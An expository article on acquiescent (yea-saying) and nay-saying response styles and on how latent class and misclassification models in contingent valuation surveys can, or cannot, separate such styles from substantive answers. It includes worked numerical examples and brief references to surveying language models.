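# Yea-saying and nay-saying in surveys of language models: can latent class models separate response style from substantive answers?

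## Response styles, yes/no questions and hidden classes

Yea-saying is the tendency to answer yes, or to agree, regardless of a question's content. Nay-saying is the same tendency toward no. Psychologists have studied such habits since about the First World War, because the number of yes answers on a questionnaire reflects the respondent's habit as well as their opinions. Economists who use surveys to value wetlands or clean rivers face the same problem. Some of them address it with latent class models, which are statistical models that assume each respondent belongs to one of several unobserved groups, each with its own answer probabilities. Researchers now also give questionnaires to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a prompt. A method built for people may not sort a program's answers in the same way.

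A single yes to a survey question is not enough to tell whether the answer reflects the substance of the question, a general tendency to agree, or the wording. Suppose a resident answers yes to "Should the city close its centre to private cars?" The resident may have thought about traffic and want less of it, may agree with most things an interviewer proposes, or might have answered no to "Should the city ban people from driving downtown?" If a language model also answers yes, it might produce answers in favour of the policy under any phrasing, its training might have pushed it toward agreeable replies in general, or the answer might depend on a few words of the prompt.

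It helps to add a reversed item, a rewording under which yes expresses the opposite view, such as "Should the city keep its centre open to private cars?" (Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives define reversed items as those the researcher has to recode so that every item on the scale points the same way.) The answers are consistent if 60 percent of a sample say yes to closing the centre and 40 percent say yes to keeping it open, but not if the second figure is 55 percent. The net yes tendency measures this inconsistency as the sum of the two yes rates minus 100 percent, which gives 15 percentage points in the second case. A negative figure would mean a lean toward no.

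Even then, a positive figure could reflect either a habit of agreeing or the wording of the question. A habit of agreeing should also appear on unrelated questions, such as those about taxes or television, while a wording effect is limited to the particular sentence. Separating these effects from each other and from substantive answers, which depend on the content of the question, requires many questions and some assumptions about how people answer them.

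### Yeasayers, naysayers and the "myth"

In the early 1940s, Lee Cronbach noticed that some students chose "true" on true-false examinations more readily than others, whatever the item. Researchers at first treated this habit mostly as a nuisance in testing. In their 1960 paper "Yeasayers and Naysayers", Couch and Keniston studied it for its own sake, as a personality variable. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, they found that people who acquiesced on personality questionnaires tended to be extroverted, expressive and impulsive.

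Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is one of several response styles, which are tendencies to choose certain answers regardless of what the question says. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists nine, including a preference for the midpoint of a scale, a preference for its extremes, and "dis-acquiescence", or nay-saying. Messick reserved the term "style" for a consistency that lasts and also appears on other tests and outside testing, whereas a response *set* could be a passing disposition that a particular test brings out. The looser sense is safer for language models, since using it does not assume that the tendency lasts.

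In 1965, when Leonard Rorer published "The Great Response-Style Myth", researchers disagreed about whether acquiescence is a lasting trait in people. According to *ACQUIESCENT RESPONSE TENDENCY* (Ray, 2005), critics of reversed items took from Rorer the argument that different measures of acquiescence often barely correlate with one another. If the people who say yes too often on one questionnaire don't do so on the next, there is no general trait of yea-saying to correct.

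Ray's reply, which is mostly practical, is that the measures do sometimes correlate, that nobody has found a reliable way to predict when, and that a researcher who includes reversed items can at least detect the problem. Ray also tried to show that acquiescence affected the answers of 177 Australian students to a dogmatism scale. Yea-sayers tend to agree with opposed items, which weakens the negative correlation between the two halves of the scale, so that correlation should become more strongly negative as yea-saying fades. It went from −0.34 among first-year students to −0.51 among third-years, but with 74 students in one group and 51 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

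Others answered Rorer by narrowing the claim. Peabody (1966), in *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, argued that agreement bias was a major factor on authoritarianism scales but not on the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory. The authoritarianism scales used ambiguous items and scored them all in one direction, and Peabody thought people fell back on the bias when uncertain rather than agreeing by mechanical reflex. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, similarly describes the original idea of acquiescence as a person's probability of agreeing with items they don't know how to answer. Messick distinguishes this from "acceptance", a readiness to take many different traits as true of oneself. Someone with that tendency may agree both that they are careful and that they are careless, without being drawn to the word "agree" itself.

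Later evidence on stability goes partly against Rorer. Jon Krosnick's 1999 review of survey research found that a person's acquiescence on two occasions correlated at about 0.75 after one month and 0.67 after four months, but only about 0.35 after four years. *Heritability of Acquiescence Bias and Item Keying Response Style* (Kam, Schermer and colleagues, 2013) cites other studies that put the four-year correlation at around 0.6. Rorer's point about generality holds up better. In Krosnick's review, people's acquiescence on one set of agree/disagree questions correlated 0.34 on average with their acquiescence on a different set answered on the same occasion. The corresponding figure for yes/no questions was 0.16.

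So a yea-sayer on one yes/no questionnaire is only slightly more likely than anyone else to be a yea-sayer on another, which is a reason not to treat "yea-sayer" as a kind of person. This is less of a problem for a latent class model, which needs the habit to last through one questionnaire but not for years.

### Why people say yes

Krosnick's preferred explanation for yea-saying is low effort. Answering well means interpreting the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and choosing a response, and respondents who are tired or bored settle for an answer that is good enough. Krosnick calls this satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon, and describes two ways it leads people to agree. Most people start by looking for reasons to agree with a statement, and some run out of energy before they look for reasons to disagree. Others skip the evaluation and agree because agreeing is easy and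 polite. Both should be more common when the question is hard or when the respondent has little ability or motivation to work at it.

*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes an account by Knowles and Condon that puts the default even earlier. In their account, respondents initially accept a statement as part of understanding it, and rejecting it takes a second, effortful step that they can skip.

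Sociologists have tended to look at the relationship between interviewer and respondent. A respondent who sees the interviewer as a social superior may go along with whatever the interviewer appears to assert. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but others did not reproduce the result.

Many psychologists favour a third account, in which some people are agreeable in questionnaires as they are elsewhere. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* cites work that ties acquiescence to agreeableness, low self-confidence and less education. But Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, list links to age, extraversion, impulsiveness and cognitive capacity, then quote other researchers who say the findings are inconsistent, perhaps because studies measure the style in different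 ways.

In their twin study, Kam and colleagues gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to 1,457 pairs of twins. They found a significant genetic component in all six personality traits but no significant one in acquiescence. This is some evidence against the idea that acquiescence is just an expression of agreeableness. It is not strong evidence, because acquiescence explained only 2.11 percent of the variance in the answers, against 33.18 percent for the personality traits, and such a small factor is hard to measure well.

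These accounts are compatible. In *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding*, Lechner and colleagues (2019) treat acquiescence as the joint product of respondent, situation and culture.

Krosnick estimates the effect of yea-saying at about 10 percent, based on several kinds of comparison. Across ten studies, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. Across eight studies, agreement with an assertion was 14 points higher than support for the same view when people had to choose between two stated positions. Across seven studies, 22 percent agreed with both a statement and its reversal and 10 percent disagreed with both, so there were also nay-sayers, though fewer. In experiments that asked no questions, people were told to guess which answers the experimenters had in mind, and they guessed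 "agree" much more often than "disagree".

### One belief, two wordings

Individual questions vary a lot around the average of 10 percent. Hill and Roberts (2023) measured this variation in a study of political rumours and facts. They ran six surveys in the United States and China with a total of 53 questions, most of them from other researchers' published work, and wrote a second version of every question in which agreement meant the opposite. For example, "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" became "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". For each question, they randomly chose which version a respondent saw. They then recoded the answers so that both versions measured endorsement of the original claim, with "don't know" counting as non-endorsement. If people answered by content alone, the endorsement rates for the two versions would match apart from sampling error.

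They mostly did not match. On all but one of the 53 questions the original wording produced the higher rate of endorsement, sometimes by a little and sometimes by an enormous margin:

| Claim | Endorsement, original wording | Endorsement, opposite wording |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused to say whether he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% |
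| Candidates should accept the outcome even if they narrowly lose | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes count | 24% | 12% |

The exception was a question about government planning of the September 11 attacks, where the original wording drew 12.5 points less endorsement. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias on factual questions. This is slight evidence against the idea that low effort alone explains the bias, since payment should increase effort.

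Hill and Roberts checked whether the bias arose because some reworded questions were not exact opposites of the originals. For example, "need not accept the outcome" is arguably weaker than the reverse of "should accept" it. They set apart 35 questions whose second version did little more than add or remove "not". The bias averaged 8.9 points on these questions and 7.3 on the more loosely reworded ones, so inexact opposites do not explain the result.

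Hill and Roberts's correction assumes that the pull toward agreement is equally strong under both wordings. If so, the pull raises measured endorsement in one version by as much as it lowers it in the other, and the midpoint is the estimate of belief. For the FBI question, that estimate is 43 percent, with a bias of 21 points in each direction. They say they have not tested this assumption, and they advise researchers to report the two versions separately as well.

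The design yields an average over a sample. No respondent saw both versions of the same question, and the correction does not label anyone a yea-sayer. Hill and Roberts found that the bias was larger among some groups, including very conservative and very liberal respondents, younger people and those with less education. But a gap of ten points between two wordings can arise because a tenth of the sample says yes to everything, or because everybody leans slightly toward yes when unsure. Researchers can use a latent class model to try to identify any respondents who say yes to everything.

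### Bids and hidden groups

Much of the use of such models has been in contingent valuation, a survey method that asks whether people would pay a stated price for a good that has no market. For example, a researcher describes a plan to restore a wetland and asks, "Would you pay $10 a year in extra tax for this?" Other respondents are asked about a different amount, or bid, such as $50 or $200. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for the plan, so the share of yeses should fall as the bid rises, and the researcher estimates the wetland's value from how fast it falls. Yea-sayers say yes at any bid, which makes the wetland look more valuable than it is, while nay-sayers say no at any bid, which makes it look less valuable.

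Suppose that of every 100 respondents asked whether they would pay a given price, 20 always say yes, 10 always say no, and 70 answer by content. These proportions are the class shares, and those of the yea-sayers and nay-sayers are usually written π_Y and π_N. If 60 of the 70 who consider the price accept a bid of $10 and 7 accept a bid of $200, the researcher sees 80 yeses at the low bid and 27 at the high one. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that more than a quarter of the public would pay $200, but only one in ten of those who considered the price would.

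The same figures also give the probability that an individual respondent is a yea-sayer. Of the 27 people who say yes at $200, 20 are yea-sayers, so a person who gives that answer has a 74 percent chance of being one. For a person who says yes at $10, the chance is 20 in 80, or 25 percent. The probability that a respondent belongs to a class, given that respondent's answers, is called the posterior class probability. There is still about one chance in four that the person who said yes at $200 meant it, and further answers from the same person would raise or lower that figure.

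In a real survey, the researcher doesn't know the 20, the 10 and the 70, and must estimate the sizes of the groups and their answer probabilities together from the yes and no answers alone. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (Newman, 2025) describes the general family of models for doing this, which statisticians use with many kinds of data. Fitting one gives both a division of the observations into groups and a probability distribution for each group. The identification problem is whether yes/no answers can determine the group sizes and answer probabilities uniquely, however many people respond, and the answer is not reassuring. For example, a bird-watcher who would gladly pay $250 for the wetland says yes at every bid up to $200, and those answers can't distinguish the bird-watcher from a yea-sayer.

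## What the models assume and what yes/no data can identify

Consider a survey that asks each respondent once whether they would pay for the wetland plan, and varies the bid, A, from one respondent to the next. The three-class model divides the sample into yea-sayers, nay-sayers and people who weigh the price. If F(A) is the probability that someone who weighs the price accepts bid A, the yes rate in the whole sample is:

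Pr(yes at bid A) = π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) × F(A)

Yea-sayers add the same amount to the yes rate at every bid and nay-sayers add nothing, so the rate changes with the bid only because of the remaining respondents, whose share is 1 − π_Y − π_N.

The model also needs a form for F. People who weigh the price say yes when their willingness to pay is at least as high as the bid, so F(A) is the share of them whose willingness to pay is A or more. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, derive this relation from the assumption that respondents choose whatever gives them the most utility. Researchers often give F the logit form, an S-shaped curve with an intercept a and a slope b:

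F(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bA)))

With b negative, the curve falls from near one at very low values of A to near zero at very high ones.

### A worked example

In an invented survey, 15 percent of the sample are yea-sayers, 10 percent are nay-sayers and 75 percent weigh the price. The probability that someone in this last group accepts a bid follows a logit curve with an intercept of 2 and a slope of −0.04. Half of them accept a bid of $50, because 2 − 0.04 × 50 is zero, where the curve equals one half.

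| Bid | Yes rate among those who weigh the price | Yes rate in the whole sample | Chance that a yes comes from a yea-sayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 83% | 77% | 19% |
| $50 | 50% | 53% | 29% |
| $100 | 12% | 24% | 63% |
| $200 | 0.2% | 15% | 99% |

Mean willingness to pay is the area under the yes curve, because a person who would pay up to $80 adds a yes at every price from zero to $80. If the researcher takes every yes literally and sets an upper limit of $200, the mean is about $70. Among those who weigh the price, it is about $53. Yea-sayers account for $30 of the $70 (15 percent of $200), and that part grows in proportion to the limit the researcher picks. With a limit of $500, the literal mean is about $115, while the mean among those who weigh the price is still about $53.

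The median is much less sensitive than the mean. Half the whole sample would accept a bid of about $53, compared with $50 for those who weigh the price. Hanemann and Kanninen found the same contrast in real surveys, where a change of statistical method usually made little difference to the median but could change the mean considerably.

A researcher who distrusts the logit curve can use the Turnbull estimator, a common method that assumes no particular shape. Economists regard it as conservative because it rounds everyone's willingness to pay down to the nearest bid in the survey. For the four bids in the table it gives $56, which is more than the true mean among those who weigh the price. More than half of that comes from the yeses at $200, and adding a bid of $500 would raise the estimate to about $101. Economists speak of fat tails when yes rates stay high at the top bids. Parsons and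 Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, argue that fat tails cause trouble both for estimators that assume a curve and for those that don't, so switching between them doesn't solve the problem.

### Reading the shares from the ends of the curve

At $200 almost everyone who weighs the price refuses, so the yes rate has levelled off at π_Y, or 15 percent. If the researcher could also find bids so low that everyone who weighs the price accepts, the yes rate there would level off at 1 − π_N, or 90 percent. Observing both flat ends would identify both shares without any assumption about the shape of F in between.

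In this example, the data do not cover the low prices at which the yes rate would level off. Even at a price of zero the yes rate is only 81 percent, because under this logit curve 12 percent of those who weigh the price would turn the plan down for free, perhaps because they dislike wetlands. The yes rate only comes close to 90 percent at large negative prices, where the survey would be offering people money to accept the plan. A researcher who assumes that nobody who weighs the question would refuse a free improvement would conclude that 19 percent of the sample are nay-sayers, when the true figure is 10 percent. Fitting the logit curve would give the correct figure, but only by extending an assumed curve to prices for which there are no data.

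A nay-sayer also gives the same answers as someone who has considered the wetland and values it at nothing. Hanemann and Kanninen discuss a "spike" model, in which a fraction of people have a willingness to pay of exactly zero. Its formula is the three-class formula without yea-sayers and with the zero-value group in place of the nay-sayers.

We can observe the upper end of the yes curve, where 15 percent say yes at $200, but these people are all yea-sayers only if people like the bird-watcher, who would gladly pay $250, are very rare. Hanemann and Kanninen point out that, without an assumed form for the curve, a survey gives information about it only at the bids offered. A bid of $2,000 would help because fewer people could sincerely say yes to it, although respondents may not take such a price seriously.

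The logit version of the model also needs at least four different bids, because each bid supplies one yes rate and the model has four unknowns (the two shares, the intercept and the slope). With exactly four bids, the model will usually fit the yes rates perfectly whether or not it is true, so testing it takes at least five. More flexible mixtures need many more. Hanemann and Kanninen cite a result by Follmann and Lambert for a mixture of logit curves that differ only in their intercepts. With k distinct bids, the researcher can identify at most √(k + 2) − 1 curves, so two groups require at least seven bids and three require at least fourteen. The three-class model needs fewer because it fixes the answers of two of its groups in advance.

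An unpriced question such as "Should the city close its centre to private cars?" has no curve. If π_Y and π_N are the shares of yea-sayers and nay-sayers, and s is the support among people who answer by content, the yes rate is π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) × s, which is one equation with three unknowns. A yes rate of 60 percent is consistent with 60 percent support and no yea-sayers or nay-sayers, with 20 percent yea-sayers, 10 percent nay-sayers and 57 percent support among the rest, or with 60 percent yea-sayers and 40 percent nay-sayers, in which case nobody considered the question. A larger sample would measure the yes rate more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases.

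### Yea-sayers or flipped answers

The fixed background rate of yeses in contingent valuation came from biometrics. When biologists test a poison, some animals die whatever the dose, so statisticians add a background mortality rate to the curve relating deaths to dose. In the 1980s Hanemann treated the bid as the dose and added a background probability of saying yes, θ, which gives a yes rate of θ + (1 − θ) × F(A). This is the three-class formula without nay-sayers.

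Kanninen (1995), in *Bias in Discrete Response Contingent Valuation*, arrived at a similar model through outliers, answers that a fitted model makes very unlikely, such as a yes at an enormous bid. Kanninen's model allows that the yes probabilities may be too high. Hanemann and Kanninen add that Kanninen found a second interpretation of the formula with θ, in which every respondent answers by content but a proportion θ of the noes are mistakenly recorded as yeses.

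Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, developed the version with errors in both directions, and one of their applications was to survey data on whether people had changed jobs. Suppose a true no becomes a recorded yes with probability α0, and a true yes becomes a recorded no with probability α1. The recorded yeses are then the true yeses that survive, (1 − α1) × F(A), plus the true noes that flip, α0 × (1 − F(A)). Together they make:

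Pr(recorded yes at bid A) = α0 + (1 − α0 − α1) × F(A)

This is the three-class formula with α0 in place of π_Y and α1 in place of π_N. The worked example would still have the same expected yes rate at each bid if everyone weighed the price, but each true no had a 15 percent chance of turning into a yes and each true yes had a 10 percent chance of turning into a no. So if each respondent answers only once, the data cannot distinguish people who always say yes from random errors that can affect anyone's answer.

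The distinction matters for labeling individual respondents or predicting their next answers, but it may not matter for estimating the wetland's value. *Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation with 'Dont Know' Responses and Misreporting* (Fraser and Balcombe, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a reported yes is a true one. Applied to the worked example, its formula gives 86 percent for a yes at $50. In the class model, only 71 percent of the yeses at $50 come from people who weighed the price, and the rest come from yea-sayers. But if yea-sayers have the same spread of values as everyone else, half of them would pay $50, so the chance that a yes matches the person's true willingness to pay is again 86 percent.

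Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that researchers can estimate the error rates and the curve together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. This works if α0 + α1 is less than one. Otherwise the recorded answers would be unrelated or negatively related to the true ones. The class model meets the condition as long as some people weigh the price. Hausman also warns that the method needs a strong assumption about the shape of F. Hug (2010) argues in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models* that only the assumed functional form separates the error rates from the rest of the model, and cites Lewbel's work for more general conditions.

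If a researcher ignores the errors, the curve looks too flat. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* cites the 1998 result that, when errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, the observed effect of a variable differs from its true effect in proportion to the sum of the two error probabilities. In the worked example that sum is 25 percent, so a $10 increase in the bid around $50 lowers the yes rate by about 7.5 points instead of 10. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassification of only 2 percent led to significant bias even in large samples.

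Correcting for the errors can make the estimates less accurate. Hug simulated data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 observations and compared the corrected model with an ordinary probit, a close relative of the logit. When both error rates were equal and Hug estimated them as a single number, the correction began to improve the estimates at an error rate of about 5 percent, depending on the sample size and the coefficient. When Hug estimated two separate rates that were in fact equal, the ordinary probit had the smaller typical error at every sample size. A survey with a few hundred respondents and one answer from each is therefore unlikely to give useful separate estimates of π_Y and π_N, even when the model is correct.

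The yes curve can help rule out errors that people make because they are unsure of their own preferences. Fraser and Balcombe consider a version of their model with such errors, which become rarer as the choice becomes more clear-cut. Hardly anyone would then mistakenly accept an absurdly high price, so the yes rate would fall to zero as the price rose. A yes rate that levels off well above zero is evidence against this explanation. The remaining explanations are errors unrelated to the price, people who ignore the price, and people who really would pay.

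A second answer from the same person can help distinguish yea-saying from accidental yeses. Suppose the survey also asks about an unrelated good that hardly anyone would buy at $200. If 15 percent of the sample are yea-sayers, about 15 percent will say yes to both questions. If instead 15 percent say yes to each question by independent accident, only about 2 percent will say yes to both.

### An item and its reversed form

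When a question has no price to vary, the researcher can instead ask each respondent both the item and its reversed form. If people who answer by content are perfectly consistent, supporters say yes to the item and no to its reversal, and opponents do the opposite. Then only yea-sayers say yes to both and only nay-sayers say no to both, so the yes-yes rate equals the share of yea-sayers, π_Y, and the no-no rate equals the share of nay-sayers, π_N.

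Suppose 18 percent of a sample answer yes-yes, 12 percent no-no, 49 percent yes-no and 21 percent no-yes. The 70 percent who gave consistent answers are the content-driven respondents, and 49 of those 70 support the policy, so true support among them is 70 percent.

A common alternative is to average the two wordings. The yes rate is 18 + 49 = 67 percent on the item and 18 + 21 = 39 percent on the reversal. The reversal therefore implies 61 percent support, and the average of 67 and 61 is 64. This is below the true 70 percent because yea-sayers and nay-sayers each give one answer for the policy and one against, which pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. In general, the average equals 50 percent plus (1 − π_Y − π_N) times the distance of true support from 50 percent, which here is 50 + 0.7 × 20.

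Hill and Roberts's midpoint has the same weakness if yea-sayers of this kind exist, because the pull toward agreement then generally differs between the two wordings. Here the yes rate is 3 points below the true 70 percent on the item and 9 points above the true 30 percent on the reversal.

The net yes tendency follows from the same two equations:

Yes rate on the item = π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) × s

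Yes rate on the reversal = π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) × (1 − s)

Their sum is 1 + π_Y − π_N, because s cancels. Subtracting one gives the net yes tendency, π_Y − π_N. In the example it is 67 + 39 − 100 = 6 points, which equals 18 − 12. A net yes tendency of zero may therefore mean that no respondent has a response style, or that 20 percent of the sample are yea-sayers and another 20 percent nay-sayers.

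If each respondent sees only one of the two wordings, the data contain the 67 and 39 percent figures but not the combinations of answers to both wordings. Those figures are consistent with any share of yea-sayers from 6 to 39 percent, with the share of nay-sayers always 6 points lower. Support among the content-driven respondents could be anywhere from 65 to 100 percent. So an experiment that splits the sample between wordings can estimate the difference between the shares of yea-sayers and nay-sayers, but not the size of either class.

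The assumption of perfect consistency is also doubtful. A resident who wants the centre closed only at weekends could reasonably say no both to closing it and to keeping it open, and the model would count this person as a nay-sayer. People also misread questions. Suppose each answer from a content-driven respondent has the same small chance, e, of coming out wrong, independently of the other answer. Such a respondent then gives yes-yes with probability e × (1 − e), and no-no with the same probability. The pair of questions yields three independent figures, since the four percentages must add up to 100, but there are now four unknowns. Each row of this table fits the 18, 12, 49 and 21 percent exactly:

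| Assumed error rate per answer | Yea-sayers | Nay-sayers | Support among content-driven respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 12% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 70% |
| 15% | 6% | 0% | 71% |

The estimate of support and the 6-point difference between the two classes hardly change. But the sizes of the classes depend almost entirely on an error rate that we can't estimate from a single pair of questions.

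A second pair of questions on an unrelated topic could settle the matter, if yea-sayers also say yes to both of those. With no errors, 18 percent of the sample would say yes to all four questions, compared with 11 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, because a respondent who answers based on content now has to make two mistakes to look like a yea-sayer. The assumption that yea-sayers are consistent across topics is doubtful for people, because Krosnick reported a weak correlation between acquiescence on different sets of yes/no questions.

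### Local independence

Latent class models that use several answers from one person usually assume local independence, meaning that the answers are unrelated to one another within a class. The probability of a set of answers within a class is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and any correlation between answers in the full sample comes from the mixing of classes. Newman uses such a product over respondents and questions as the standard model for surveys.

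Content-driven respondents violate this assumption if the model puts them all in one class. If 70 percent of them support a policy, the product rule predicts that 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent, will say yes to both the item and its reversal, although a consistent respondent never does. Giving supporters and opponents separate classes fixes this. A latent class model for a reversed pair therefore has four classes, for yea-sayers, nay-sayers, supporters and opponents, and further topics may require more opinion classes.

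Priced questions raise a similar difficulty. Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016), in *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, study surveys in which people choose repeatedly between the status quo and various programmes. They give a formula, from earlier work by von Haefen and colleagues, for the share of the sample who pick the status quo every time. This share is p plus (1 − p) times the product of the P's, where p is the share who would always pick the status quo and P is the probability that an ordinary respondent picks it on a given occasion. The second term covers ordinary respondents who happened to prefer the status quo each time. In the yea-saying case, the corresponding share of the sample who accept every bid is π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) times the product of the F(A)'s.

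Repeated answers can also rule out a class. As Brown and colleagues note, a person who has once chosen a programme cannot belong to a class that never does. Likewise, a respondent who says no even once isn't a strict yea-sayer, though answering yes every time doesn't prove that someone is one.

How much each further yes raises the chance that a person is a yea-sayer depends on local independence. In the worked example, a person who accepts a bid of $100 has a 63 percent chance of being a yea-sayer. If the person also accepts $100 for two more goods, and the three answers are independent among people who weigh the price, the chance rises to 99 percent. But F(100), the share of those people who accept $100, is 12 percent because they differ in how much they would pay. If those 12 percent are rich, they will accept all three bids, and the chance stays at 63 percent.

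Many contingent valuation surveys follow a yes with a higher bid and a no with a lower one. A yea-sayer accepts both bids, so the yes-yes rate is π_Y + (1 − π_Y − π_N) × F(higher bid). Kanninen's paper includes a similar model, with a background probability of answering yes-yes. The design also allows a check, because the share who accept $20 in a group that gets it as the opening bid should equal the share who accept both bids in another group that gets $10 and then $20.

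Hanemann and Kanninen report that real surveys have repeatedly failed this check. Fixed classes of yea-sayers and nay-sayers can't explain the failures, because yea-sayers accept $20 and nay-sayers refuse it in either group. Something about the second question must change people's answers. Hanemann and Kanninen suggest that some respondents resent the new price as a crude attempt at bargaining and say no, while others feel challenged or guilty and say yes. The second reaction is a form of acquiescence that the follow-up question causes, so a model with permanent yea-sayers would misdescribe it.

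### Fitting the model

If the researcher knew each person's class, estimation would be easy: count the yea-sayers and nay-sayers, then fit a curve to the rest. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in 1977, gets around the missing information by working with probabilities of class membership. For the priced model it goes as follows:

1. Guess the two class shares and the intercept and slope of F.
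2. In the E step, use these guesses to calculate each respondent's posterior class probabilities. For a person who said yes at bid A, the probability of being a yea-sayer is π_Y divided by the predicted yes rate at A. For a person who said no, the probability of being a nay-sayer is π_N divided by the predicted no rate.
3. In the M step, treat these probabilities as fractions of people. The new π_Y is the average probability of being a yea-sayer across the whole sample, and the new π_N is the corresponding average for nay-sayers. Then refit F, and let each respondent count only to the extent that they probably weighed the price.
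4. Repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the worked example, suppose equal numbers of people face each of the four bids and the researcher starts by guessing that π_Y is 5 percent and π_N is 10 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, the researcher holds F at its true values. The first E step assigns a 96 percent chance of being a yea-sayer to those who accepted $200 but only 7 percent to those who accepted $10. Averaging these probabilities over everyone, including those who said no, gives a new π_Y of 8.3 percent. The next two rounds bring it to 10.7 and 12.3 percent, and later rounds approach 15 percent more and more slowly.

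The algorithm never lowers the probability of the observed answers in any round, but it can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. Hug fitted the misclassification model with a different algorithm. It often failed to converge, and its success depended strongly on the starting values, which is a common symptom of weak identification.

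The classes also come without labels. Caudill, Groothuis and Whitehead (2006), in *Testing for Hypothetical Bias in Contingent Valuation*, use EM to divide yes answers into two hidden kinds, one from people who would really pay and one from people who wouldn't. The model fits equally well if the two kinds are swapped, so Caudill and colleagues order them from the less common to the more common. That makes the numbering unique, but the researcher still has to argue that one kind consists of yea-sayers.

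Newman describes the same problem, known as label switching, in methods that draw many possible classifications at random instead of searching for a single best one. Class 1 in one draw may be class 2 in the next, so averaging over all the draws gives each respondent an equal probability of being in every class. Newman prefers to let the labels switch and then build the single grouping that best matches all the draws.

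The problem disappears if the model defines yea-sayers in advance as people who say yes with probability one, since that class can't swap places with any other. Brown and colleagues give another reason to fix such probabilities. A logit curve can approach zero or one but never reach them, so when a group of people always makes the same choice, the estimated coefficients grow without limit. They regard this as a "smoking gun" for people who follow a fixed rule. But when the probability is fixed at one, a single no, even by mistake, excludes a person from the class. A researcher can instead allow yea-sayers to say yes 95 percent of the time, but this adds another unknown.

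The researcher also has to decide how many classes to allow. Researchers usually fit the model with two classes, then three, then four, and compare the results using likelihood ratios or the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Newman considers this demanding and cumbersome, and worries that researchers will be tempted to skip it. Newman instead treats the number of classes as another unknown and estimates its probability distribution. In simulated surveys of 1,000 people and ten questions, the median estimate was correct for every true number from 2 to 20, though individual estimates varied considerably.

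The right number of classes in this statistical sense need not be the number of response styles. When Newman applied the method to a 2011 CBS/New York Times poll of 1,566 Americans, it gave a 74 percent probability that there were eight classes, one of which had only five members. The poll asked about topics such as the president, taxes and health care, as well as respondents' sex and marital status. Classes in such data can reflect any combination of opinions and circumstances, and the method has no component for identifying people who always say yes.

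Extra classes can also appear because the model is wrong about what happens within each class. Earlier researchers had described the daily seizures of one epileptic patient as a mixture of two or three Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts. Newman's method never produced two or three in 100,000 samples, and the most frequent number was seven. Newman concludes that either the earlier number was wrong or the seizures don't follow Poisson distributions. The same can happen in a valuation survey. If true willingness to pay has a longer upper tail than the logit curve allows, adding a class of yea-sayers will improve the fit even if every respondent considered the price.

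## What class models found in valuation surveys

In many published surveys, the yes rate stays well above zero even at the highest bids, as it would if the sample contained yea-sayers. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 studies that asked people a single yes/no question about a price. To compare the surveys, they divided each bid by the highest bid in its survey. At bids averaging 56 percent of the maximum, an average of 35 percent of respondents said yes. At bids averaging 88 percent of the maximum, 23 percent still did. (The top figure is 88 and not 100 because they merged neighbouring bids where the yes rate rose with the price, which happened in 22 percent of comparisons.)

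For contrast with the real data, Whitehead and colleagues worked through a textbook exercise about buying farmland and letting it return to wetland. The yes rate falls from 91 percent at $5 to 2 percent at $50, and six ways of estimating willingness to pay all give between $18 and $21. With the real data, the estimate depends heavily on the method. An ordinary logit curve gave a negative mean in 18 percent of the data sets, which would imply that the average person wants payment to accept the good. Cutting off the negative part of the curve gave averages about four times as large as the more conservative estimates.

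In economic theory, the probability of a yes must be zero once the bid reaches a person's income, because, as Hanemann and Kanninen point out, nobody can pay more than they have. But the bids in these surveys usually stop far below that. Hanemann and Kanninen also mention a study by Carson and colleagues whose data were consistent with a much lower ceiling, 2 percent of income. Even that ceiling is $1,000 for someone who earns $50,000, so many yeses at $200 could be sincere.

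So 23 percent is an upper limit on the average share of strict yea-sayers in these surveys. The true share is probably lower, because the yes rate was still falling near the top of the range of bids. If it kept falling at the same pace, it would reach zero at about one and a half times the highest bid, which would mean there were no strict yea-sayers.

### Two kinds of yes

Caudill and colleagues used respondents' incomes, habits and opinions to separate people who said yes and would really pay from people who said yes but wouldn't. Their model treats no and the two kinds of yes as three options, each with a probability that depends on the price and the respondent's characteristics. Since the survey records only yes or no, the split between the two kinds of yes has to come from how the total yes rate varies with price and characteristics.

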